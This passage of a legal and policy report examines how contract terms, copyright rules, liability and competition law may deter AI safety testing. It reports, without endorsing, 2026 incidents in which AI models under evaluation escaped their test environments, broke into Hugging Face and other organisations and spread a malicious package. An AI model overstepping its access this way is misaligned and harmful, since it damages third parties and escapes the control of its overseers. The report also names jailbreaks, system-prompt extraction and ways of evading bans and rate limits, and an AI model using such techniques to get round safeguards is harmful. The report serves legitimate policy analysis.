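| Sends thousands of automated prompts | Limits on volume and on automated tools | Anti-hacking law, if the traffic damages the service |
| Uses jailbreaks | Bans on getting past safeguards | The damage clause of anti-hacking law; anti-circumvention law, though probably not |
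| Opens a second account | Bans on evading a suspension | Anti-hacking law, because closing the first account may have withdrawn her permission |
| Obtains illegal output | Bans on illegal content | Criminal law on that kind of content |
| Publishes | Confidentiality terms, if she agreed to any | Defamation law, if she gets a fact wrong |

She breaks the contract at almost every step and probably knows it. She doesn't know whether the company will notice or, if it does, whether it will close her account, write to her university or sue.

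### The diagnosis of 2024

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a March 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre of MIT and 22 colleagues, reported that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney prohibited jailbreaks and other methods that researchers had used for many published safety findings. A company could close a researcher's account without giving a reason. Among the seven developers compared, only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney showed any sign of an appeals process.

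The paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. It withholds most of the details to protect the people involved, but it names one co-author, the artist Reid Southen, who found that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted material. Midjourney suspended him repeatedly. The company also warned in its terms that if users knowingly infringed someone's rights and this cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

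A researcher banned for one test may lose the account she needs for all her other work. According to the paper, many researchers therefore waited for someone else to go first, then copied what that person had done without being punished. Some shared sensitive findings only with close contacts. Others had reason to choose tamer subjects, such as attacks that produce text instead of disturbing images. A researcher who does this still publishes, so the number of papers stays the same while the riskier behaviour goes unexamined.

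Researchers also did much of their testing on Meta's Llama models, which they could run on their own machines without risking the loss of an account. Meta's licence still applied, and it ended access for anyone who used the model's output in intellectual property litigation.

These observations come from informal discussions among the co-authors and their colleagues. The paper acknowledges that the sample leaves out people who chose not to do safety research or were put off by legal doubt. Those are the people an estimate most needs to include. The co-authors were also campaigning for protection, which gave them a reason to stress the harm. The paper reports suspensions at four companies, but it gives neither the number of suspensions nor the number of testers, so readers can't calculate a rate. Ten suspensions would be 1% of 1,000 testers but 20% of 50.

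### Company terms since then

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI set for users of their large language models. The researchers collected the terms in November 2025 and found no changes in January 2026. All five companies prohibited platform abuse, which often included getting past safeguards or evading a ban. The researchers conclude that studying how easily users can break a model's guardrails "would be prohibited despite its importance", whether or not it counts as red-teaming.

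The terms also created doubt about research unrelated to jailbreaks. OpenAI required its approval for national security uses, but the researchers found no direct link for requesting it. Anthropic prohibited most systems that infer people's emotions, and its rules against deceptive techniques left psychologists unsure whether ordinary experiments were allowed. Google spread its rules over several documents, so it was hard to tell which applied. A dispute with xAI would go to Texas and one with DeepSeek to Hangzhou, so the same test can carry quite different risks depending on whose model it uses.

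Davidson and colleagues studied documents and left interviews with affected researchers for later work. Their comparison is therefore better evidence about the exposed share than about the response share. Nearly every uninvited jailbreak study of these five companies' hosted models, which run on the company's computers, is exposed to a contract claim or a ban, but the comparison doesn't show how many researchers drop such studies. A company can, however, waive its usage rules in a separate policy, as OpenAI did in 2024 for some academic safety research after seeing a draft of the *Safe Harbor* paper.

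Terms can also change quickly. Dent (2026), in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, reported one such change on 11 June 2026. An estimate should give the date of the terms it relies on, and anyone reusing it should read the current terms first.

### The request for an AI research exemption

The most detailed argument over whether law chills AI testing took place before the US Copyright Office, during its last review of exemptions from section 1201. In 2023 a petitioner named Weiss asked for permission to bypass the locks on generative AI models in order to study bias. The request was supported by a group of academics, the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection of security research, and HackerOne, a company that runs flaw-reporting programmes. These supporters widened it to "trustworthiness" research, which also covered discrimination,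 copyright infringement and other harmful output. They argued that the existing exemption for security research might not cover such work, because a model that discriminates by race may have no security flaw. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of the research.

The opponents included an app developers' association and the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They said the exemption was broad enough to cover disc players containing AI. Their stronger objection was that the supporters had not identified any digital lock they needed to break. The researchers' obstacles were contracts and account bans, and the Copyright Office cannot excuse anyone from a contract.

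The supporters' evidence of harm was weak on this point. They cited *Masterkey*, a jailbreak study that left the Chinese chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment, partly because repeated attempts led to account suspensions. They also cited the case of Southen, who opened two more accounts after Midjourney banned him, lost those and his subscription fees, but still completed the project. The *Safe Harbor* paper, which they cited as well, gave no example of an AI study that anyone had abandoned because of section 1201.

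### Why the Copyright Office refused

In October 2024 the Register of Copyrights, who heads the U.S. Copyright Office, recommended refusing the request. The Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) accepts that the research is valuable and probably does not infringe copyright, but finds that section 1201 is not what holds it back.

Section 1201 applies only if someone circumvents a measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A measure does that if, in normal use, people must supply information or apply a process, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. A password is the standard example. Circumventing a measure means avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing it without that authority. The Register applied these definitions to each technique the supporters described.

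| Technique | Does section 1201 cover it, in the Register's view? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a new account after a ban | No | The tester logs in with valid details, and most district courts do not treat that as circumvention |
| Waiting longer between prompts after hitting a rate limit | No | Waiting respects the limit, and OpenAI's own documentation explains how to do it |
| Switching internet addresses to avoid a rate limit | Probably not | At least one court has rejected a similar claim, because the block left other ways in |
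| Jailbreak prompts | Probably not | Countless ordinary prompts pass the filters, and the system processes a jailbreak like any other prompt |
| Further training that weakens a model's safeguards | Probably not | Harmless training can weaken them by accident, so they are hardly a lock |
| Breaking into the login system | Possibly | A login system is a genuine access control, but nobody proposed to do this |

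The Register also found it unclear whether AI models are copyrightable and whether prompting a hosted chatbot legally counts as accessing the model.

An exemption written like the existing one for security research would have been little use anyway, because it would have required the operator's permission, and the testers who complained were working on other people's servers without it. The Register said that dropping this condition would be a "dramatic expansion". It would also have required the Register to consider the cost to companies of the computing power that uninvited testers use.

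The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises on these exemptions, partly disagreed. It accepted that new accounts and rate-limit workarounds fall outside section 1201, but thought that using a jailbreak to extract a system prompt would be circumvention. A system prompt is a set of hidden instructions that developers often give a model and train it not to reveal. NTIA also believed academics who said that section 1201 deterred them, apart from any risk to their accounts. The Register called these statements vague and noted that they included no example of a project anyone had dropped.

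### What the refusal says about a chilling effect

The Register was deciding whether the supporters had met a burden of proof, and their failure to meet it does not show that the chilling effect is zero. The finding that section 1201 probably doesn't apply does not show this either, because a tester who gives up a jailbreak study for fear of a law that does not cover it is a clear example of the effect. The Register considered this possibility but said she could not conclude that the fear was stopping research, because she saw no objective basis for it and had no examples of its consequences.

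The Register's argument about account bans is less convincing, because bans and legal risk can both deter researchers. The academics had said that the risk of losing an account might dissuade researchers "by itself", and she treated this as a sign that the law was not the cause. In an invented example, 100 possible tests are worth between $0 and $5,000 each to the researchers who would run them, spread evenly. For each test, the risk of a ban has an expected cost of $2,000 and the risk of a lawsuit one of $1,500. Together they stop the 70 tests worth less than $3,500. Removing only the legal risk would allow 30 of those tests, and the risk of a ban would still stop the other 40.

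The legal part is probably small for section 1201, because no example of an AI company using it against a tester came to light. Contract and anti-hacking claims could make it larger, and an exemption from section 1201 would not have protected testers from either.

Some supporters of the request counted the refusal as a partial win. In a post on the Hacking Policy Council's campaign, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy said AI red-teamers had "cause to celebrate", because anyone threatened under section 1201 over a jailbreak can now point to the Office's reading. The Center also listed remaining legal risks, including anti-hacking law and breaking encryption for AI research that is not about security. The Register thought an exemption might have done harm by implying that similar work outside its terms was illegal when it probably was not.

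A court need not follow the Office's reading. The closest recent test came in July 2026, when a judge dismissed Google's section 1201 suit against a company for scraping its search results. Google may file again, according to Mike Masnick of Techdirt. The defendant sold access to the results, so the case is weak evidence of how Google would treat a researcher. It does show that a large AI developer has been willing to sue under section 1201 over automated queries to a public service.

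The refusal could also help measure the effect of legal doubt, because it clarified the law without changing anyone's duties. Doubt should have fallen most for ordinary jailbreak studies and least for attempts to extract system prompts, where the two agencies disagreed. If legal doubt was deterring testers, the number of ordinary jailbreak studies should have risen relative to the number of extraction studies after October 2024, beyond any earlier trend. This test would be weak, because many testers have probably never heard of the decision and both kinds of study depend heavily on which new models come out.

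### The 2027 cycle

The next review began in June 2026. Petitions closed on 24 August, and on 28 October the U.S. Copyright Office published a notice sorting the requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes. The Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) gives these dates but identifies only Class 8, on software repair. The October notice would show whether any class covers AI research. The first round of comments closes on 7 December 2026, opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March.

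If none of the ten covers AI research, testers will probably have to wait until October 2030, when exemptions from the cycle after this one should start. The existing exemption for security research seems likely to continue in the meantime, because the Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which will go through the full process.

In 2024 the Register invited supporters of an AI exemption to return if they could show that section 1201 itself harms AI research. A few signed statements, each describing a planned study, the access control it would have had to bypass and the legal advice that stopped it, would be stronger evidence than another general letter about chilling effects.

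### Tests whose output is a crime

An outsider who tests whether an image generator will produce child sexual abuse material risks breaking the law. In some places the request alone is illegal, and if the safeguards fail, she has made the material. Such tests are needed. Davidson and colleagues cite reports that users of xAI's chatbot Grok generated at least 20,000 sexualised images of women and children in the weeks after 25 December 2025.

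When the law plainly forbids a test, the missing research results from a clear ban and should not count in an estimate of a chilling effect. The chilling effect is on related work that is lawful. A researcher who studies violent or adult sexual images may fear that the model will return an illegal image she did not ask for, and so avoid image generators altogether. This fear may partly explain why researchers turned to text, as *Safe Harbor* describes.

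The *Safe Harbor* paper recommended that governments issue guidelines for testing illegal content and, where appropriate, protect testers through a statute or a statement of prosecution policy. The British government moved in this direction in November 2025, when it proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let it authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test models for abuse material. The scheme would protect only authorised testers, so the legal position of independent academics without approval would not change. In the United States, the Justice Department's 2022 guidance on good-faith research concerns anti-hacking charges, so it would not protect someone who generated abuse images.

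### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Outsiders lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 overnight on 12 June 2026, when the US export controls described earlier led Anthropic to shut off both models. According to Masnick (2026), Fable 5 had been open to the public, and Mythos 5 only to organisations that Anthropic had vetted.

The shutdown necessarily stopped outside tests of both models while it lasted. For Fable 5 that was at most eight weeks, because Anthropic was loosening the model's biology safeguards by 7 August (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). News coverage focused on people who used the model to protect other systems. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reported that about 100 security leaders wanted the ban reversed, and that the Chinese company Zhipu AI was filling the gap with its model GLM-5.2. *US Limits on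 Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) noted that such tools help attackers as well as defenders. Defenders can use a rival's model to look for flaws in their own networks, but researchers studying Fable 5's safeguards need access to Fable 5 itself.

None of this was a chilling effect, because there was no model to test and so nobody had to guess whether a test was lawful. The episode may cause one later, though that is only a prediction so far. Officials acted after hearing about a jailbreak, so a researcher who finds another may hesitate to report it if the report could take a product off the market, and the company may be less inclined to invite her to test its models.

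Fable 5's safeguards could also hinder outside research without any legal threat. When they detected possible harmful use, they switched the conversation to an older model, Opus 4.8. A tester who did not notice the switch would have recorded the wrong model's answers. In August, Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% so that fewer harmless requests would be blocked, but it kept blocking fields such as virology and toxicology. Estimates of the effect of unclear law should exclude biology studies that researchers dropped because of these blocks.

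### The companies' case

Companies have good reasons for broad terms. A criminal's jailbreak can look exactly like a researcher's, and an exemption for anyone who claims to be a researcher would be easy to abuse. Broad terms let a company close a suspicious account without first proving the owner's intent. The Fable 5 case also suggests how much a single jailbreak can harm a developer.

AI companies can also point to their restraint. The *Safe Harbor* paper itself describes OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. The Register found no sign that operators of hosted AI had used section 1201 to deter this kind of research, and it listed many studies that ran into no apparent trouble. *Masterkey*, for example, tested jailbreaks on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and Google's Bard, and reported no incident.

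This is decent evidence that few published testers have been sued, and a tester who thinks a lawsuit likely is probably overestimating the risk. It is weaker evidence about bans, which leave no public record unless the researcher complains. It also covers only completed studies. Testers still face uncertainty if they depend on a company's goodwill to avoid being sued or banned. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic offered protection to some security researchers but reserved "sole discretion" to decide who had acted in good faith, so a tester could not know in advance whether a critical finding would affect that decision.

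### Counting the tests nobody ran

Terms of service, lawsuits, public statements and some bans leave records, but the only way to learn about abandoned tests is to ask the people who abandoned them. The evidence before the Copyright Office did not include a survey of AI testers like the 2017 survey of security researchers.

Such a survey could reuse the 2017 design, in which legal worries were one of several possible reasons for dropping a project. It should list losing an account as a separate reason, because the Register and the academics disagreed about that distinction. It should also ask whether the researcher moved to an open-weight model. Inviting only people who have published jailbreak studies would repeat the flaw in the *Safe Harbor* sample. Students who switched topics and applicants rejected by company access programmes would be harder to find but more informative.

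There may be too few outside testers for a precise survey. If about 30% of testers had dropped a project for legal reasons, a survey would need about 320 respondents to estimate that share to within five percentage points. In 2017, about 8% of invitations produced usable answers. At that rate, researchers would have to invite about 4,000 outside testers, and there may not be that many. With 110 usable answers, as in 2017, the margin of error would be nearly nine points either way.

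AI companies could supply the missing ban rate more easily. They know how many accounts they closed for breaking safeguards, how many owners appealed by saying they were doing research, and how many of those got their accounts back.

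## Safety work inside AI companies, court evidence and competition law

A company needs nobody's permission to test its own model, so the account bans and anti-hacking laws that worry outside testers seldom hinder it. Its lawyers worry instead that a test can produce evidence against the company. Suppose a researcher reports in March that a chatbot sometimes encourages users to harm themselves, and the company changes nothing. If a user comes to harm in June, the family's lawyers can demand the report and use it to prove that the company knew of the risk.

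### What a company risks by knowing

American civil procedure lets each side demand the other's relevant documents, including internal emails and research. Evidence that a company knew of a danger helps to prove negligence, which depends on whether the company knew or should have known of it. Such evidence can also support a claim for punitive damages, which courts add to punish a defendant for ignoring a known danger.

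Legal protections cover less than researchers may expect. Attorney-client privilege keeps requests for legal advice confidential but doesn't cover the underlying facts, so copying a lawyer into a study doesn't make its results secret. A federal rule of evidence stops plaintiffs from using a repair made after an injury to prove negligence, but most courts still admit the internal investigation that led to it.

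A company can also face liability for risks it didn't know about. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held that manufacturers must know what an expert would know about their products and must test them. A company that avoided an obvious test may have to explain why.

As an example with invented figures, suppose a product has a hidden danger. If the company finds the danger and removes it for $1 million, it faces only claims for harm already done, with a 60% chance of losing $4 million. If it finds the danger and does nothing, it has a 90% chance of losing $30 million, most of it punitive damages. If it never looks, it may lose $10 million, with a probability that depends on how courts treat a failure to test.

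| Company's choice | Courts rarely fault a failure to test | Courts often fault it |
|---|---|---|
| Never looks | 30% chance of losing: $3 million | 60% chance of losing: $6 million |
| Finds the danger and removes it | $3.4 million | $3.4 million |
| Finds the danger and does nothing | $27 million | $27 million |

If courts rarely blame a company for not knowing about a danger, finding it leaves the company $400,000 worse off, even if the study is free, but if courts often do, finding it saves the company $2.6 million. If the repair cost $5 million instead of $1 million, the company would save money by not knowing in either case. Companies therefore have the least reason to study dangers that are expensive to remove, such as those in a feature that earns much of their revenue.

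When a company drops a lawful study for this reason, that is a chilling effect, but legal uncertainty causes only part of it. The penalty for ignoring a known danger is fairly clear, but it is uncertain how courts will treat a company that did not look for dangers. Clearer law would bring back only the studies that companies drop because of that uncertainty.

### Research on young users at social media companies

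The best-documented case involves Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked internal documents, including research in which some teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies. Meta responded that press reports had misrepresented the research, and that many teenagers in the same studies said Instagram helped them.

The Washington Post reported in September 2025 that current and former Meta employees had given Congress documents about the company's response to Haugen's leak. By their account, Meta changed its rules for research on sensitive subjects, including children, about six weeks after the leak. They said its lawyers suggested that researchers either involve a lawyer, so that privilege would cover their communications, or describe their findings more vaguely and avoid words such as "illegal". Jason Sattizahn,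 who had studied Meta's virtual reality products, said his boss had ordered the deletion of a recording in which a teenager described adults propositioning his younger brother. Meta replied that the employees had used a few examples to create a false narrative, and that privacy rules require companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without parental consent. It also said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022.

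According to a brief by American school districts suing social media companies, which Reuters reported in November 2025, Meta ended a 2020 project after people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta said it had stopped the work because the method was flawed.

The most direct evidence of a link to liability comes from a separate case brought by the District of Columbia. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams refused to let Meta withhold certain communications as privileged, concluding that its lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings to reduce its legal exposure. Meta said the discussions were routine legal advice and that nobody had destroyed any findings. The ruling is stronger evidence than the plaintiffs' brief because a judge had examined the dispute, but it did not decide whether Meta had broken the law.

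This is good evidence that legal risk changed how Meta's researchers worked and wrote. It doesn't give a response share, because nobody outside the company knows how many studies researchers proposed before and after 2021. The 180 approved studies show that research continued, but they don't show what the lawyers removed. Bad publicity could also explain part of the change, since Haugen's leak would have embarrassed Meta even if nobody could sue.

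### What AI companies have written down

There is little comparable evidence from AI companies. No filing or whistleblower account has come to light that shows one dropping a safety study on its lawyers' advice, though critics have used internal warnings against AI companies in court. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reproduces a plaintiffs' summary accusing OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic". Employees who read such complaints learn that a written warning may end up in court. The public would probably learn whether any of them have stopped writing warnings only through a leak or a lawsuit, as happened at Meta.

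Some lawyers give the opposite advice. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) advises companies that test models with reduced safeguards to record the risk assessment, the containment measures and who approved the decision. They argue that a company can use this record to defend itself against a charge of recklessness. The record helps only if the company took the precautions described in it.

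### The test break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, with some of their safeguards switched off. The models exploited a flaw in the only software connecting their test environment to the outside, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Cohen and colleagues count about 17,000 actions in under two days.

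OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a testing partner's environment was connected to it by mistake. In one run, a model uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins.

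It is unclear whether the American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers these events, because it requires intent and no court has decided how to assess intent when an AI agent does the hacking. Cohen and colleagues suggest relying on a clause that punishes recklessly causing damage, but that clause still requires intentional access, so a prosecutor would first have to attribute the agent's break-in to a person or the company. Cohen and colleagues cite the 1991 appeal ruling that upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-replicating program spread without further direction. But Morris released his program on purpose, whereas OpenAI was trying to keep its models contained. In Britain, the law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks the Computer Misuse Act may not cover negligent or reckless release of such a system.

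Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI in California on 29 September. It relies on the state's anti-hacking law and on a statute, in force since January, that stops a defendant from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. It alleges that staff acted "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Willful blindness means deliberately avoiding the truth, and courts can treat it as knowledge, so a company that chose not to look might not escape liability.

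Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises LASST's timeline, in which agents first reached the internet by 26 May, and OpenAI took the compromised software offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later. If that is right, OpenAI knew of a serious problem before the attack on Hugging Face. Much of the complaint draws on OpenAI's technical report and on a report by METR, an independent evaluator, both published on 26 August.

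OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". LASST is seeking court orders, not damages (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a separate suit on 16 November, accusing OpenAI of testing dangerous technology without enough safeguards. OpenAI replied that the case targets a problem facing "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). That defence could hurt OpenAI in court, because a negligence claim requires foreseeable harm, and legal experts cited in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* think more frequent incidents would make such break-ins easier to call foreseeable.

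### Whether Europe's research exemption applies

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce their risks. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Nobody has settled how the Act applies when a model escapes from a closed test.

MLex (2026) reported in September that the European Commission thought internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied, "That is not enough for legal certainty." Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, argued that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent escapes. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under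 human direction’*, reported that by October lawyers were arguing that the exemption put the tests beyond the Act's reach.

The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information that month, after it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that Bloomberg's sources expect formal investigations in December or January, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The sources say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

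This legal uncertainty is real and could affect testing in opposite ways. A company that expects the exemption to apply has a reason to keep a risky model in research for longer. If it expects investigators to examine every failed test, it may run fewer tests with safeguards off and so learn less about what its models can do. However, a regulator that requires risk assessments also makes skipping them legally risky.

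### What changed after the break-ins

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that internal and external evaluations had resumed under new conditions, including sealed test environments and live monitoring. Some high-risk training remained on hold. OpenAI also paused some model work over safety concerns, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

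None of these pauses is good evidence of a chilling effect. A company whose models have just broken into strangers' computers has good reason to stop regardless of the law. Outside partners may find the new conditions expensive, but the expense would come from safer testing rather than unclear law.

Disclosure increased, at least at first. OpenAI had less choice than Anthropic, because Hugging Face had announced the intrusion five days before OpenAI took responsibility. Anthropic disclosed break-ins that might otherwise have stayed secret, and urged other developers to run similar reviews. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its makers intend). A month later it also blamed alignment failures, naming two problems it said it had described in earlier publications. A plaintiff could quote that passage to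 argue that Anthropic already knew about them. Anthropic also gave METR access to its transcripts and let employees share confidential information with the investigators.

Companies' fear of lawsuits evidently did not prevent these disclosures, but most of them came before LASST quoted OpenAI's report in court. A better test would compare incident reports published before and after 29 September. If later reports give fewer dates and less of the models' recorded reasoning for incidents of similar severity, the lawsuits are a plausible cause. The comparison would also need to include incidents that outsiders discovered, since fewer reports could also mean that containment had improved.

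### Agreements between rivals

Competition law can also discourage safety work, because some safety measures are effective only if rivals adopt them together. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and companies that break it risk criminal charges and private suits for triple damages. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, without weighing their benefits. They are also wary of safety as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

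A developer that decides on its own to delay a model faces little risk under Section 1 of the Sherman Act because it makes no agreement. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) contrasts this with a contract that would require developers to stop certain research whenever an outside evaluator found dangerous capabilities. Such a contract could look like an agreement to limit output. Sharing test methods or warnings is less risky if the companies leave out prices and launch plans.

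In 2026, the best-known calls to pace AI development were addressed to governments. In the July open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. US competition law generally protects companies that lobby for a law, even one that would restrict competition.

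In September, subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the four companies illegally coordinated a slowdown and so made subscriptions less valuable. The subscribers do not object to the companies asking for regulation, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from competition law that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Given the administration's response, companies have good reason to expect little leniency. But if a private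 pact to slow development is illegal, an estimate of the chilling effect should count only the lawful cooperation that companies avoid, such as exchanging test results.

### Telling doubt from excuse

A company can also cite legal risk to avoid work it never wanted to do. Competition law offers a fairly good way to test for this, because the Justice Department will review a proposed collaboration and state whether it intends to challenge it. A company with real doubts could submit a specific plan for sharing safety results. A company's claim is less convincing if it cites the law for years without requesting a review, or if it seeks immunity far wider than its plan requires. The claim is also less convincing if the company blames competition law for how fast it develops AI but never slows down in ways it could lawfully do alone.

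The best evidence of whether legal risk ended an internal study is a dated record of why the study ended. Legal advice that names the study and predates the decision suggests the company had real legal doubts, while a legal explanation that first appears after public criticism suggests an excuse. It would also help to know whether the company accepts similar legal risks when the work is profitable. If the study doesn't resume once a court or regulator removes the risk, the law was probably not the main obstacle.

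## Releasing open-weight models under unclear liability and release rules

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 overnight, but copies of an open-weight model stay on other people's machines whatever a court or regulator later decides. The developer also cannot monitor how people use those copies. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* says that Meta cannot see the inputs or outputs of a downloaded Llama model.

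An open model also earns its developer little. Any company with servers can host it, and competition among hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing, as Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* points out. People harmed by something a stranger built with the model may still blame its developer. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators of both parties want makers of advanced models, as well as users, to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses the models.

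An open release therefore brings the developer a small private benefit and a large possible loss. Careful testing may do little to reduce that loss if users can remove the safeguards.

Being unable to recall released weights also makes waiting more attractive. In the earlier invented example, releasing before a court ruling was worth $40,000 on average and waiting was worth $63,000, because a developer that had already released would owe $200,000 if it lost. Suppose a rival offers the same model only through its own servers. If it loses, it can withdraw the model that day, having earned $10,000 and owing, say, $20,000 for one year's harm. Launching at once is worth $67,000 on average to the rival, so it launches while the open developer waits.

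### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models released before the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", meaning that it matches the most advanced models and could do damage across the EU. The developer can contest this, and the Commission can also designate models trained with fewer operations.

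| Duty | Closed model | Open model that qualifies for the exemption | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
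| Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights and let anyone use, change and share the model without charge. The law firm BCLP notes that a licence limited to research or non-commercial use does not qualify. The exemption reduces paperwork but does not apply to the largest models.

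The duties are harder to interpret once the weights are public. A developer can assess risks before release, but if the Commission designates the model afterwards, the developer must reduce risks in copies it cannot reach. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The rule is clearer for people who modify an open model. They normally take on a developer's duties only if their own training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and those duties cover only the modification. If the original figure is secret, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

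Suppose a developer trained a model without systemic risk using 9 × 10²⁴ operations. Someone modifying it could use up to 3 × 10²⁴ operations if the developer's figure were public, but only about 3.3 × 10²², 90 times less, if it were secret. Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law firm's blog, adds that whether a modification is a "significant change" still depends on the case, and that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the one-third limit.

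### Liability for what others build

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces the EU's old product liability law for products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Injured people must show that a product was defective and harmed them, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can presume a defect if the maker withholds relevant evidence, or if technical complexity makes proof too difficult and a defect is likely. The law firm Covington (2025) expects the change to bring more claims.

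The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course ...". A university that posts a model on a public repository is probably exempt. A company is not exempt if it charges for the model, or if it takes users' personal data in exchange and uses the data for more than improving the software. The exemption is less clear for companies that give a model away and profit from it indirectly. The directive's definition of commercial supply includes products given away free, and its preamble cites sponsoring campaigns as an example. A court could therefore decide that Meta supplies a free model commercially if the model promotes Meta's other products.

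Whether a file of weights is a product is also unsettled. The preamble counts AI systems as products but excludes information and "the mere source code of software". Weights are neither source code nor a complete AI system, so a judge might rule either way.

If a company builds a model that was released non-commercially into a product, the company is liable, not the model's developer. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside its maker's control and then sells it also counts as its manufacturer. The original developer can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after release.

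Three other provisions weaken that defence. Courts must consider foreseeable use, which can include misuse, so an injured person might argue that safeguards anyone can remove were defective from the start. A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the developer's liability to the victim, and a licence cannot exclude that liability.

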